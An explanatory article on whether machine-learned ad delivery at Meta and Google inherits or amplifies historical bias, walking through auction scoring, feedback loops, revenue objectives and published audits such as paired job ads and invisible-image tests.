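# Can machine-learned ad delivery inherit or amplify historical bias?

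## How an advertising platform decides who sees an ad

Online advertising platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and Google use machine learning to choose which users see which ads. An advertiser describes the people it wants to reach. The platform then chooses which of those people see the ad, one viewing at a time, relying heavily on predictions of who will click or buy. When the ad offers a job, a home or a course of study, those predictions help determine who finds out about it, and critics argue that they perpetuate past inequalities.

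Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, placed Facebook ads for lumber, supermarket cashier and taxi jobs, much as an ordinary employer would. They gave every ad the same target audience, which included men and women, Black and white, and asked Facebook to optimize for clicks. In the most skewed results, the lumber ads reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, the cashier ads one that was 85% female, and the taxi ads one that was 75% Black. The researchers do not claim that job ads in general are delivered this unevenly.

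### Targeting and delivery

Targeting is the advertiser's choice of who may see an ad. Facebook has let advertisers choose users by age, place or interest, upload a list of named people, or ask for users who resemble those on the list. Early worries about discrimination centred on these tools. In 2016, ProPublica journalists bought housing ads that excluded users with particular "ethnic affinities". Facebook later withdrew targeting by age, gender and ZIP code for housing, employment and credit ads as part of settling several lawsuits.

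That reform could not have changed the lumber result, because the lumber ads already had neutral targeting. The skew arose in ad delivery, the platform's choice of who within the targeted audience sees the ad. The platform has to choose because the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the targeting and uses the platform, is usually far larger than the budget can cover. For the tests that measured race, Ali and colleagues uploaded lists of at least 800,000 voter records and typically ran an ad for six hours on a budget of $20 a day. Only a small fraction of the people on those lists could have seen a given ad, and Facebook's software chose which ones did.

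### One auction, step by step

Platforms decide which ad to show a person by holding an auction for each opening. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Mashayekhi and colleagues, 2023) gives an inside account of the process at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. When a person scrolling through the app is about to reach a spot reserved for an ad, the system gathers the ads whose targeting fits that person, narrows them down through several ranking stages, and enters the remaining ads in the auction. The ad with the highest score wins and appears on the screen.

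The advertiser is absent from all this. It has set a budget, and Meta generally bids on its behalf, user by user, out of that budget. Meta calls the score that decides the auction "total value", and Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula as:

**Total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score**

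The estimated action rate is the platform's learned prediction of how likely this person is to click or take whatever other action the advertiser wants. The ad quality score estimates the overall quality of the ad's content, such as its text and image. Timmaraju and colleagues write the score with only two terms, an advertiser bid and a quality bid. They define the advertiser bid as how much money showing the ad once is worth to the advertiser, which fits the longer formula if that value already includes the predicted action rate. Imana and colleagues stress that Meta's models control all three quantities and that the advertiser sees none of them.

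An example with invented numbers shows how a gap of one percentage point in predicted click probability can decide who sees an ad. Suppose the platform bids $4 per click for a job ad whose quality score is worth one cent. It predicts a 3% chance that a certain man will click and a 2% chance that a certain woman will. The ad then scores 13 cents for him and 9 cents for her. If the best rival ad scores 10 cents for each of them, he sees the job ad and she sees the rival. Rival scores vary between auctions, so over thousands of auctions a similar gap between men and women would skew the audience toward men but not exclude women.

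The actual process has more steps. Platforms try not to show someone the same advertiser's ads in quick succession, and they may spread a budget over the day, so an ad can be left out of an auction it would have won. Before the auction, a stage that engineers call retrieval narrows the set of candidate ads. Meta (2024) introduced a system named Andromeda for this stage. An ad that retrieval drops never gets a total value, so the formula describes only the last of several points at which a person can miss an ad.

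Google describes a broadly similar design for its Display Network, the websites and apps where it places ads. According to Google's *About the Display Network ad auction*, the auction ranks ads by bids, campaign goals and quality score, and is meant to show ads to the users to whom they are most relevant. Most of what follows concerns Meta, because it has published much more detail about its models and outside researchers have studied its ad delivery closely.

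### What the prediction models learn from

An estimated action rate comes from records of what people did before. Meta's main source of these predictions is now the Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM), a foundation model, meaning a very large model whose learning feeds many smaller ones. According to Meta (2025), GEM trains on the content of ads and on people's engagement with both ads and ordinary posts. Meta derives two kinds of input from this data. One is a person's activity history, which can run to thousands of clicks, views and other events in order. The other is a set of fixed attributes, such as the person's age and location and the ad's format and creative (its text, headline and image).

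Behaviour outside the apps also counts. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) includes purchases among the events the models take as input, and the newest version of GEM predicts actions people take on advertisers' websites. Clicks and purchases are rare compared with the billions of times people scroll past an ad. Meta calls these signals "very sparse" and describes learning from them as one of GEM's main challenges.

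GEM is too slow and costly to score every ad as a person scrolls, so it passes what it has learned to hundreds of smaller user-facing models, partly by training them to reproduce its predictions. Until recently, each app and each kind of prediction had its own system. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Meta’s Generative Ads Model (GEM)* that a single central model now predicts clicks and conversions jointly across Facebook, Instagram and Meta's other surfaces. A conversion is an action beyond the click that the advertiser wants, such as a purchase or a sign-up. If the central model picks up a group difference in one part of the business, it has more ways to spread it than the earlier systems had, though nobody has yet shown that this happens.

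Alongside GEM, Meta uses a very large model called the Adaptive Ranking Model to help choose ads in under a second. It launched on Instagram in late 2025 (Meta, 2026).

Most job ads are new and have no record of their own, so the models use their content to fill the gap. According to Meta, features drawn from an ad's content are especially helpful when the ad or advertiser has little history. *Meta says its expanded processing capacity is driving ad results* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes the company's claim that another system, GenRecs, can predict relevance "even with brand-new ads with little engagement history". Predictions for a new lumber ad can therefore start from how people responded to similar ads. Critics see this as the main way historical bias enters the formula.

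Meta judges these models by the responses they bring in. Li and colleagues credit GEM with 18.9% more conversions and a 12% higher click-through rate, the share of showings that lead to a click. Rijo (2026) points out in *Meta says its GEM ads model lifted conversions 18.9% across its apps* that Meta gives no baseline, period or method for these figures, but they still show that Meta is trying to increase clicks and conversions.

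The ad auction works on the same principle as it did in 2019, when the lumber ads ran, but the models that supply its predictions have changed. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026) traces the company's recommendation models from early deep-learning systems, through models that process a person's history as a sequence, to GEM and the Adaptive Ranking Model. The lumber ads ran long before GEM, so a percentage measured in 2019 does not estimate how Facebook would deliver the same ad today.

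### Objectives, impressions and reach

The platform's predictions depend on the advertiser's objective, which is the result the advertiser wants. In 2019 Facebook grouped objectives into awareness (as many showings as possible), consideration (clicks and other engagement) and conversion (sales, for instance). The advertiser bids on the chosen result, and the platform looks within the audience for people likely to produce it. An employer who chooses clicks is therefore asking the platform to find people likely to click. Ali and colleagues used the click objective for their job ads. Predictions of individual response should matter less in an awareness campaign, because the advertiser is paying for the ad to be shown.

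Ad delivery can be measured in impressions, the number of times an ad appears, or in reach, the number of different people who see it. The choice can affect whether a campaign looks balanced. Suppose 80 men each see a job ad once and 20 women each see it four times. Men and women each account for 80 impressions, but the ad has reached four times as many men as women.

Ali and colleagues measured reach, so their 90% is a share of people. The 2022 settlement between Meta and the US Department of Justice is based on impressions instead. It led Meta to build its Variance Reduction System, which is meant to bring the makeup of an ad's viewers closer to that of its eligible audience. Imana and colleagues object that a platform can meet a target based on impressions by showing an ad repeatedly to the same users. For a job ad, reach seems the better measure, because seeing a vacancy a fourth time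 adds much less to a person's chances than seeing it the first time.

### Skew and unlawful discrimination

Skew here means a demographic difference in who sees an ad, measured against a stated baseline, whether or not the difference is wrong. The baseline matters because a figure such as "60% women" could simply reflect who uses the platform or who was online that afternoon. One possible baseline is the eligible audience. Another is a second ad that runs at the same time, to the same audience and with the same budget, and differs only in the feature under test. Researchers call these paired ads, and they are useful because the time of day and the make-up of the audience affect both ads alike.

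Some difference between the audiences of two ads is normal. Meta intends it, and an advertiser of shoes, for example, pays for this sorting. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025), a study by Meta staff and academics, examined 181,890 tests in which advertisers compared versions of a campaign. Meta randomly assigns users to be eligible for one version or another, so the eligible groups start out alike. The people who saw each version often did not match. In these tests, 22% of the measured differences in their average characteristics exceeded a fifth of a standard deviation, a common threshold for a difference that matters. In tests that compared users eligible to see a campaign with a randomly chosen group from whom Meta withheld it, only 0.16% of differences were that large. Among tests whose versions shared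 the same objective, targeting, budget, bidding and placement, the imbalance disappeared, though only three tests qualified, and a wider search added 17.

US federal law bars discrimination against protected classes (groups defined by traits such as race or sex) in jobs, housing and credit, because these are central to people's lives and the country has a long history of excluding people from them by race and sex. The ban also covers advertising, since a person who never learns of a vacancy cannot apply for it and has no rejection to challenge.

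Skew in the delivery of a job or housing ad does not prove a violation, and Ali and colleagues write only that it might break anti-discrimination law. Responsibility is also hard to assign, because the advertiser may not know of the skew and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for what others publish on them. Ali and colleagues suggest that a platform will find it harder to claim to be a neutral publisher if it shapes the audience itself. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development had already taken Facebook to court, accusing it of "encouraging, enabling, and causing" violations of the Fair Housing Act. Facebook answered that the department had "no evidence" that its delivery systems played a part in discrimination.

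### Three explanations of skew

There are three competing explanations for skewed delivery like that of the lumber ads. Critics of the platforms argue that the models have learned group differences that past inequality and stereotypes left in the data, and that platforms reproduce those differences in ad delivery as they pursue revenue. A second explanation is that other advertisers bid more for some groups than for others, and the platform has too little data to predict well for everyone. A third is that the predictions are broadly right, because groups differ in their interest in a job or their qualifications for it.

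The invented auction shows why these causes are hard to tell apart. If the platform estimates that the man and the woman each have a 3% chance of clicking, the job ad scores 13 cents for both. If a cosmetics company then raises the best rival score for the woman to 14 cents, he sees the job ad and she does not, as before, even though the platform predicted no difference between them. Separating learned bias from real interest is harder still, because both affect the score through the estimated action rate. A 2% estimate for a woman has the same effect in the formula whether it reflects her own wishes or a stereotype in the data.

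## The argument that delivery inherits bias from past data and revenue goals

The critics who argue that ad delivery inherits past inequality are mainly computer scientists, among them Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski, Aleksandra Korolova and Basileal Imana. They have also run many of the experiments on the question. Across several papers, their argument forms a chain:

1. Past inequality and stereotypes affect which ads people saw and what they clicked, bought or applied for.
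2. The platform records this behaviour and trains its models on it.
3. The models pick up features that stand in for gender or race, even if nobody supplies gender or race directly.
4. The models predict that one group is less likely to respond to a certain kind of ad.
5. The ad wins fewer auctions for that group, so fewer of its members see it.
6. The platform trains its models on the results, which contain little information about that group's interest in such ads.

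The last step turns the chain into a loop, because the audience for one ad affects the predictions for the next.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, apply this reasoning to for-profit colleges in the United States. These colleges have historically aimed their recruitment at racial minorities, and Black students make up 25% of their student body, compared with 14% at public colleges. Platforms predict a person's interest partly from what "similar" users have done. A Black user who has never looked at a for-profit college may therefore get a higher score for its ads than a white user, because other Black people once responded to the college or were targeted by similar colleges. The harm comes from seeing too many of the ads, because students at for-profit colleges default on loans more often and earn less than comparable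 students elsewhere.

*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) compares two employers of delivery drivers. Men make up 98% of the drivers at Domino's, a pizza chain, while more than half of the drivers at Instacart, a grocery service, are women. The two jobs require similar qualifications, but a model trained on historical data could learn the difference between the workforces and send the two ads to different people.

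Both studies found skew on Facebook or Meta's wider platform in the direction that this reasoning predicts, and both attribute it to the platform's algorithms. Biased training data is their hypothesis for why the algorithms produce this skew. Ali and colleagues wrote in 2019 only that steering ads by historical data "may inadvertently" skew their delivery. The 2021 paper describes biased training data as the 2019 study's hypothesis. In 2024, Imana and colleagues still called it a "concern" that algorithms serving "the platform's long-term business goals" might propagate historical biases. The question has stayed open because outsiders cannot see the training data or the scores. Meta gives advertisers only totals of who saw an ad, without a breakdown by race.

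### How much of the chain has evidence behind it

Employment and enrolment figures document past inequality well, but they do not record clicks, and nobody outside Meta has checked whether its click records contain the same gaps. Click rates do not always follow employment patterns. Ali and colleagues describe an earlier campaign for careers in science and technology, fields with a shortage of women, in which women clicked on the ad at a higher rate than men, yet more men saw it.

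A recent case is consistent with the chain but does not confirm it. For *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with a US state agency that used Google search ads to promote help for small businesses. Women own 39% of American businesses, and the agency wanted to avoid widening that gap. Its ads went disproportionately to users whom Google had labelled male. A model that had learned from past business owners could produce this result, but so could competition from other advertisers, which Corpus and Koenecke list among the main causes of skew. They did not try to separate the two explanations.

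The platforms themselves say that they use recorded behaviour to make predictions, as Meta does in its accounts of its models. Those predictions help determine which ads win auctions because they are part of the total value formula.

Experiments also provide good evidence that models can find stand-ins for gender. Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool found users who resembled those on an advertiser's list. When Facebook settled the lawsuits over housing, job and credit ads in 2019, it added a version for such ads, Special Ad Audiences, which ignored gender and several other profile fields. Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, gave both tools the same lists of voters and ran the same ad to the resulting audiences. When the list was all women, the audience was 96.1% women with the ordinary tool and 91.2% women with the version that ignored gender.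 When the list was all men, the audiences were over 99% and over 95% men, respectively. The researchers also uploaded a list of Facebook employees, as an employer might if it wanted more people like its current staff. The resulting audience was mostly men aged 25 to 34.

Sapiezynski and colleagues do not think Facebook built the new tool incorrectly. So much online behaviour correlates with gender that a model can reproduce a gender difference without being given anyone's gender. The tool is part of targeting, so the experiment does not show what goes into the estimated action rate. Still, Meta's prediction models use thousands of events from a person's history, so they can very likely find patterns that an audience tool found in 2019.

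The evidence is weaker on whether the models predict different response rates for different groups, and whether they do so because of past inequality. In the 2019 Facebook experiments, delivery was skewed from the start of an ad's run, before users could respond, so the cause must already have been in place. This fits equally well with inherited bias and with the possibility that earlier data recorded a real difference in interest.

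There is direct evidence of the loop, in which people's reactions alter what Facebook shows them later. In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,810 American users who installed a browser extension. For some of them, the extension replaced the ads Facebook had selected with ads selected for other people. These users clicked on fewer ads, and Facebook then began showing them slightly less targeted ones. The experiment did not examine job ads or compare demographic groups, so it does not show whether the loop carries bias.

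### How an auction can enlarge a small gap

Suppose an employer bids $10 per click for a job ad, and all quality scores are zero. The model predicts that 2.0% of men and 1.6% of women will click, so showing the ad once is worth $0.20 for a man and $0.16 for a woman. In each auction, the value of the best rival ad is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0.10 and $0.22. The job ad therefore wins 83% of the auctions for men and 50% of those for women. If equal numbers of men and women are online and there is one auction per person, men make up 62.5% of the ad's viewers.

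If the platform had shown the ad in proportion to its predictions, 55.6% of its viewers would have been men. The rest of the gap comes from the auction, which gives the whole spot to the ad with the highest score. The job ad wins for a man and loses for a woman only when the best rival is worth between $0.16 and $0.20, as a third of rivals are in this example. With the same predictions but rivals ranging from $0.15 to $0.21, two-thirds would fall in that interval, and 83% of viewers would be men.

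| Bid per click | Value of best rival | Auctions won for men | Auctions won for women | Men among viewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $0.10 to $0.22 | 83% | 50% | 62.5% |
| $10 | $0.15 to $0.21 | 83% | 17% | 83% |
| $10 | $0 to $0.40 | 50% | 40% | 55.6% |
| $14 | $0.10 to $0.22 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

An auction does not always widen the gap. When rival bids range from zero to $0.40, delivery is exactly proportional to the predictions. If the employer raises its bid to $14, the ad beats every rival for both groups and the skew disappears. In all these cases the rivals value men and women equally, so none of the skew comes from rivals paying more to reach women.

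Critics often say that delivery inherits or amplifies bias, but these are separate claims. Delivery inherits a bias if it reproduces a group difference from the training data. It amplifies a bias if it produces a larger difference than the one in a stated benchmark. The example's audience, which is 62.5% male, shows amplification if the benchmark is the model's predictions, but not if the benchmark is a workforce that is 90% male, because the audience is more balanced than that workforce.

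Amplification can also occur when the predictions are accurate. If men and women really did click at rates of 2.0% and 1.6%, the auction would still produce the same 62.5%.

### When new data correct a false prediction

Now suppose the prediction for women is wrong, and they would click 2.0% of the time, as men do. The ad still wins half of the auctions for women. After 10,000 auctions, it has appeared to women 5,000 times and drawn about 100 clicks, compared with the 80 the model predicted. Retraining on these results should raise the prediction. The ad then wins more auctions for women, which produces more data, and this loop gradually corrects the bias.

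If the model starts from a prediction of 0.9%, the ad is worth only $0.09 for a woman, less than the lowest rival bid. It never wins, so no woman sees it, and retraining can't correct the error because there are no new data. A prediction just above the threshold is almost as bad. At 1.05%, the ad wins about 4% of the auctions for women, so it takes 120,000 auctions to collect the evidence that 10,000 provided before.

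If the model overestimates men's interest in an ad, the ad wins many auctions to reach men, and the shortage of clicks soon reveals the error. A system that learns only from the ads it shows therefore tends to correct overestimates faster than underestimates, which disadvantages any group whose interest it has underestimated.

*A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) expresses the underlying problem in one equation:

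**C = E × R**

R is the item's true relevance to the person. In the job example, R is whether she would click the ad if she saw it. E is 1 if the system shows her the item and 0 if not, and C is the recorded click. If E is 0, C is 0 regardless of R, so the record is the same for a woman who would have wanted the job and one who would not.

A carelessly designed system might include these zeros in its click rate, counting every ad it did not show as an ad that nobody clicked. In the example where women see the ad in half of the auctions and click 2.0% of the time, they click in only 1.0% of all auctions. A model that used 1.0% as its new prediction would value the ad at $0.10, and women would stop seeing it after one round of retraining.

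A common remedy for this problem, inverse propensity scoring, gives extra weight to responses that the system had only a small chance of observing. If the ad had a one-in-two chance of reaching a woman, her response counts double. The remedy cannot help when the chance was zero, because there is no response to weight.

Researchers who study recommender systems, which use similar methods to choose films, products or posts, treat this as a central difficulty. *DUET* (2025) calls it a critical challenge for online advertising too, because models learn from observed feedback but must make predictions for everything they could show. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) warns that even small distortions compound as people react to what they are shown and their reactions become new training data. The job example suggests that this is too general, since a small distortion can also correct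 itself if the ad keeps reaching the affected group.

The loop can also hide errors from the engineers who test the model. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a literature review, points out that feedback on recommended items can end up in the test data as well as the training data. If no women saw the job ad, the test data contain no women who clicked on it, and a model that is badly wrong about women can still look accurate.

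The same review describes loops in which people change their preferences in response to what a system suggests. If women who never see ads for a trade stop thinking of it as an option, a false prediction that they aren't interested can become true, and retraining will then confirm it. This may be the most worrying version of the critics' argument, because better data would not solve the problem. It is also the hardest to test, since such changes could take years and have many other causes.

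The people affected can do little about this. Ali and colleagues noted in 2019 that Facebook users could delete some of the interests Facebook had inferred for them, but could not control negative inferences, such as that a person does not want to work at a lumber yard.

Unlike users, the platform can remedy this by exploring, which means showing some ads despite a low prediction to learn from the response. Computer scientists often study this as a "multi-armed bandit" problem, named after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) applies the idea to a company choosing among several click predictors. The company's past data are a poor guide to which is best because the system in use at the time chose the ads, so the company has to try the predictors on live users and count the clicks.

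At least one platform has run experiments to fill such gaps. In internal slides that became evidence in the US government's antitrust case over search, Google (2023) notes that some ads "never get to show in the top position" and that it still needs to know how they would perform there, so it measured the effect directly. However, the experiments explored positions on a page, and the slides do not mention demographic groups.

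Platforms probably nearly always have some data on how women respond to a common type of job ad. Even the lumber ads of 2019 reached an audience that was 10% female. If women were just as likely as men to click on such ads, data from many campaigns should eventually have raised the predictions for women. Skew that persists in a common type of ad therefore suggests either that the groups respond differently or that correction is very slow. Slow correction is plausible, because clicks are rare and many job ads run only briefly. A complete lack of data seems more likely for small groups and unusual jobs. Nobody outside the platforms has tracked the predictions for job ads through successive rounds of training, so how much the loop contributes to skew is still conjecture.

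### Immediate and long-term revenue

Critics also object to platforms using the predictions to seek revenue, which they argue gives platforms a reason to leave skew alone. Corpus and Koenecke note that if groups respond to an ad at different rates, a platform that enforces equal delivery will perform worse even with a perfectly accurate model. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) likewise finds a trade-off between an ad platform's utility and fairness to its users. The loss of utility is especially large under statistical parity, which requires that different groups receive an ad at equal rates.

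The platform may seek immediate or long-term revenue, though. To maximize immediate revenue, it gives each spot to the ad it expects to bring in the most money now. To maximize long-term revenue, it must also consider whether users will start ignoring ads and whether advertisers will stop buying them.

Google was working on the long-term version more than a decade ago. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) studied "ads blindness", a decline in people's willingness to click after they have seen poor ads, and its opposite, "sightedness". A companion article, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015), explains the method. Google gave one group of users a modified ad system for several months while a control group kept the ordinary one, then treated both groups identically. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come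 from what users had learned during those months.

These studies found that good ads made people more willing to click later. Influenced by these results, Google changed its search ad ranking in 2011 to account for an ad's long-term effect, and over two years it removed about half of the ads from its mobile search pages.

Google's slides give a formula for long-term value:

**Long-term value = bid × predicted click rate − blindness cost**

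The blindness cost is an estimate of what the platform will lose later because showing this ad makes the user less responsive. The slides also describe Melting Pot, a set of changes that sharply reduced the number of ads. Google lost a lot of revenue at first but recovered it after several months.

*User Response in Ad Auctions* (Cai, Feng and colleagues, 2023), a theoretical paper from Google and Yale, derives a similar rule. In its model, every ad a user sees raises or lowers that user's tendency to click on the next one. The auction that earns the most over time takes each ad's ordinary revenue score and adds a correction for the ad's effect on later clicking. It sometimes shows an ad that is unprofitable in the short term because the ad keeps the user responsive.

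Newer evidence suggests that relevance also has long-term value for Facebook. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues replaced users' ads with ads meant for other people, those users eventually spent 13% less time on Facebook. Hiding 82% of ads raised time on the site by only 6% over six weeks. Meta therefore has a reason to personalize ads beyond the immediate clicks they bring in.

*Attribution Modeling Increases Efficiency of Bidding in Display Advertising* (2017) reports a test at Criteo, a company that buys ad space for advertisers. A new bidding method gave advertisers more value for less money. Criteo's immediate revenue fell, but its measure of long-term performance rose by 5.5%.

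A long-term objective could make skew worse if the platform treats a low predicted click rate as a sign that the ad will annoy someone. The same prediction would then lower the ad's value twice, first through fewer expected clicks and again through more expected annoyance. In the job example, suppose the platform sets the blindness cost at one cent for a man and three cents for a woman, because the model predicts that she is less interested. The ad is now worth $0.19 for the man and $0.13 for the woman. If the rivals still range from $0.10 to $0.22 after their own costs, men make up 75% of the viewers, up from 62.5%.

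*The Pollution Effect* (2011) makes a proposal that would have a similar effect. It suggests that search engines might earn more in the long run by raising the predicted click rate to a power greater than one before multiplying it by the bid, which favours relevant ads more strongly. Squaring the click rate would raise men's 25% advantage in the job example to 56%. The effect on the audience would depend on how the rivals' scores changed.

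A long-term objective could also reduce skew, because it gives the platform a reason to explore, which a focus on the present auction alone does not. Suppose the platform values learning more about women's interest in the job at two cents per showing. The ad's value for a woman rises from $0.16 to $0.18, and the share of men among viewers falls to 55.6%. If the platform had mistakenly predicted 0.9% for women, the two cents would raise the ad's value from $0.09 to $0.11. The ad would then win 8% of the auctions for women instead of none, and the platform could discover its mistake.

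Repeating ads less might also help. Criteo's new method showed people far fewer ads from an advertiser once they had clicked one of its ads, and other advertisers won some of the ad slots this freed.

How far a platform's self-interest can reduce skew depends on whether its click prediction is wrong. If women would click as often as men but the model predicts a rate of 0.9% for them, the wrong ad wins many auctions, and the average auction for a woman loses about four cents of total value. A platform that cares about long-term revenue would want to discover that error. But if women click less because a history of exclusion has made the job seem closed to them, the prediction is correct, and exploration will only confirm it. In that case, neither revenue objective gives the platform a reason to change its delivery unless advertisers or regulators demand it.

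No published study appears to have tested whether a long-term revenue objective increases or reduces demographic skew. Hohnhold and colleagues measured changes in clicking across the whole user population, which would not reveal a difference between groups. The 2021 study by Imana and colleagues found smaller gaps between paired job ads when the advertiser asked for reach instead of conversions, but that comparison varied the advertiser's objective, not the platform's. Only a platform could run a proper test, which would need two versions of the auction, one for each revenue objective, running side by side on similar users, with a record of who saw the job ads in each.

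## Experiments that trace skew to the platform's own predictions

Outside researchers cannot change how Facebook scores an ad, but they can buy ads and compare who sees them. Ali and colleagues did this in 2019, spending more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads. Imana and colleagues credit the study as the first to use paired ads to separate skew caused by the platform from skew caused by the advertiser's targeting and other factors. Several later audits use its design.

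### Why the ads run in pairs

If a single ad reaches 70% men, the reason may be that rival advertisers were paying more to reach women. Paired ads control for both this competition and the time of day, because they run at the same time and face the same rival bidders. If one ad reaches 70% men and the other reaches 30%, the difference must be related to the ads' content.

The researchers often ran several copies of an ad. To keep the copies from bidding against each other, they generated 20 separate lists of a million random phone numbers, and Facebook matched about 220,000 users to each list. They also repeated some experiments on all adult US users and found equivalent skew.

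To rule out chance, they compared the shares of men in two audiences with a standard test:

**Z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of men in the two audiences, n₁ and n₂ are the audience sizes, and p is the share of men in both audiences combined. The researchers counted a difference as significant if Z was at least 2.576, which happens by chance about 1% of the time. If each ad reaches 1,000 people and the combined audience is half male, a gap of about six percentage points counts as significant.

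Competition can affect two ads differently even when both face the same rivals. Suppose one ad scores 12 cents for everyone and another scores 18 cents for everyone, while the best rival is worth 10 cents for a man and 15 cents for a woman. The first ad reaches only men and the second reaches both, although the platform predicts no difference between men and women for either ad. But this effect can only skew an audience toward whichever group is cheaper to reach. It is very unlikely to give lumber jobs a 90% male audience and supermarket cashier jobs an 85% female one at the same time, so the platform almost certainly has to score the ads differently for men and women to produce that result.

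### Inferring race from voter records

Ali and colleagues had no data on viewers' race, so they inferred it from location. They used North Carolina's public voter records, which list voters' names, addresses and self-reported race. Facebook reports viewers' locations by market area, a group of counties that receive similar television and radio stations. The researchers uploaded a list of about 900,000 white voters from two market areas, Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham, and about 890,000 Black voters from four others, including Charlotte and Greensboro. If Facebook reported that someone in Charlotte had seen the ad, the researchers counted that person as Black. About 10% of delivery was outside these six areas, perhaps because people had moved or were travelling, so the researchers could not infer those viewers' race.

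The weakness of this list is that it ties race to region. If people around Raleigh were more interested in lumber work than people around Charlotte, the difference would look racial. For their housing ads, the researchers made two smaller lists with the races reversed and ran each ad to both, so that regional differences would largely cancel out. But they ran their job ads only to the large list.

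Region could therefore account for part of the racial skew in the job ads, but probably not the main part. Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues (*Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization*, 2022) advertised the same kinds of job using reversed lists and still found clear racial differences between occupations. They targeted whole states, Florida and North Carolina, instead of market areas, which cut the share of delivery outside the chosen places to less than 1%.

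### Taking an ad apart

Ali and colleagues began with two ads they expected to appeal to different groups, one for bodybuilding and one for cosmetics. Both were open to all US adults. They held the budget constant because a separate test had shown that budget alone can change the ratio of men to women in an ad's audience.

The researchers first reduced each ad to a blank image and a link. The bodybuilding ad linked to bodybuilding.com and the cosmetics ad to the website of *Elle* magazine. Even then the audiences differed a little, with men making up 48% of those who saw the bodybuilding ad and 40% of those who saw the cosmetics ad. Adding the text and headline made no significant difference to either audience, but adding the image made a large one. According to the chart's caption, the bodybuilding ad then reached an audience that was 91% male, and the cosmetics ad one that was 5% male.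 The paper is inconsistent about the 91% figure, which it gives as "over 80%" in the introduction and "over 75%" on average in its account of the experiment.

The researchers also ran mismatched ads, with the cosmetics image above the bodybuilding text and the reverse. Delivery of these ads was less skewed than that of the originals, so it seems to depend on more than the image, although the image matters most.

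Two findings count against a fairly innocent explanation for skew, that the platform starts by showing an ad to everyone and shifts toward men because they click more. First, the audience was already skewed at the start of each run. Second, when the researchers swapped the original ads' images after six hours and 32 minutes, the gender proportions reversed within an hour, without any significant change in men's or women's click rates that could have prompted the reversal. A small campaign collects few clicks in an hour, so a modest change could have escaped notice, but it's hard to see how so few clicks could have reversed the audience so quickly.

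### Images that people cannot see

These results made the researchers suspect that Facebook's software was examining the image itself and predicting who would respond. They tested this with images that software could read but people could not see. Many image files record how transparent each pixel is. If every pixel is 98% transparent, the picture is still in the file, but on a white background it looks like a blank square.

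They chose five stereotypically masculine images and five stereotypically feminine ones, and made a nearly transparent copy of each. They ran all 20 alongside five plain white images, with the same headline, text and link. They sent some of the ads to themselves to confirm that the transparent images appeared as white squares. The images stayed white only if they chose reach as the advertiser's objective. When they asked for clicks to a website, Facebook increased the contrast and the pictures became visible.

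The invisible images still affected delivery. Among all US users, the masculine images reached an audience that was about 58% male, and the feminine images one that was about 44% male. With the phone-number lists, the shares were just over 43% and 39%. In both cases, the researchers found no significant difference in delivery between an invisible image and its visible original. Everyone who saw the transparent ads saw a white square, so their reactions to the picture can't explain why the masculine and feminine images reached different audiences. Facebook almost certainly had software that classified images automatically and helped decide who saw them.

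The gaps were much smaller than for bodybuilding and cosmetics. One likely reason is that the headline, text and link were all the same. Another is the reach objective, which gives the platform less reason to look for people who will click. Even under that objective, the images made some difference.

The test doesn't show where the software's associations came from. One model may have recognised make-up in a picture, and another may have learned from years of clicks that women respond to ads for make-up. Those clicks might reflect women's tastes, social pressure, or earlier advertisers' decisions to show make-up mainly to women. Any of these could lead the platform to show a white square to more women than men. The result is strong evidence that the platform predicts who will want an ad before anyone has seen it, which the critics' argument requires, but the result would look the same if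 those predictions were fair.

### Jobs, homes and music

To see whether delivery skewed similarly by race, Ali and colleagues ran ads for lists of the year's best albums. The audience was 45% white for the general list, 80% white for the country music list, and 13% white for the hip-hop list. They accept that the platform could be showing people relevant ads, as intended, if musical tastes differ that much by race.

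The researchers then advertised eleven kinds of job, from doctor and lawyer to janitor and taxi driver. Each ad had five versions, showing a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman, or no person. The ads ran for 24 hours, and anyone who clicked went to real listings for that kind of work. Delivery was heavily skewed for the janitor, lumber, cashier and taxi ads. Together, the five janitor ads reached an audience that was over 65% female and over 75% Black.

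Eleven jobs make 55 pairs, and with that many comparisons a few would probably look significant by chance. The researchers therefore lowered the significance threshold for each comparison from 1% to about 0.02%. Most of the differences were still significant. The researchers could not tell which feature of an ad was responsible, since the text, image and link all changed from one job to the next.

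The housing ads varied in whether the home was for rent or for sale and whether it seemed cheap or luxurious. The audiences showed little gender skew, but the share of Black viewers ranged from 51% for cheap houses for sale to about 73% for luxury rentals. A simple stereotype about income would predict the reverse. A model that associated Black users with renting might produce this pattern, but the experiment cannot confirm this explanation.

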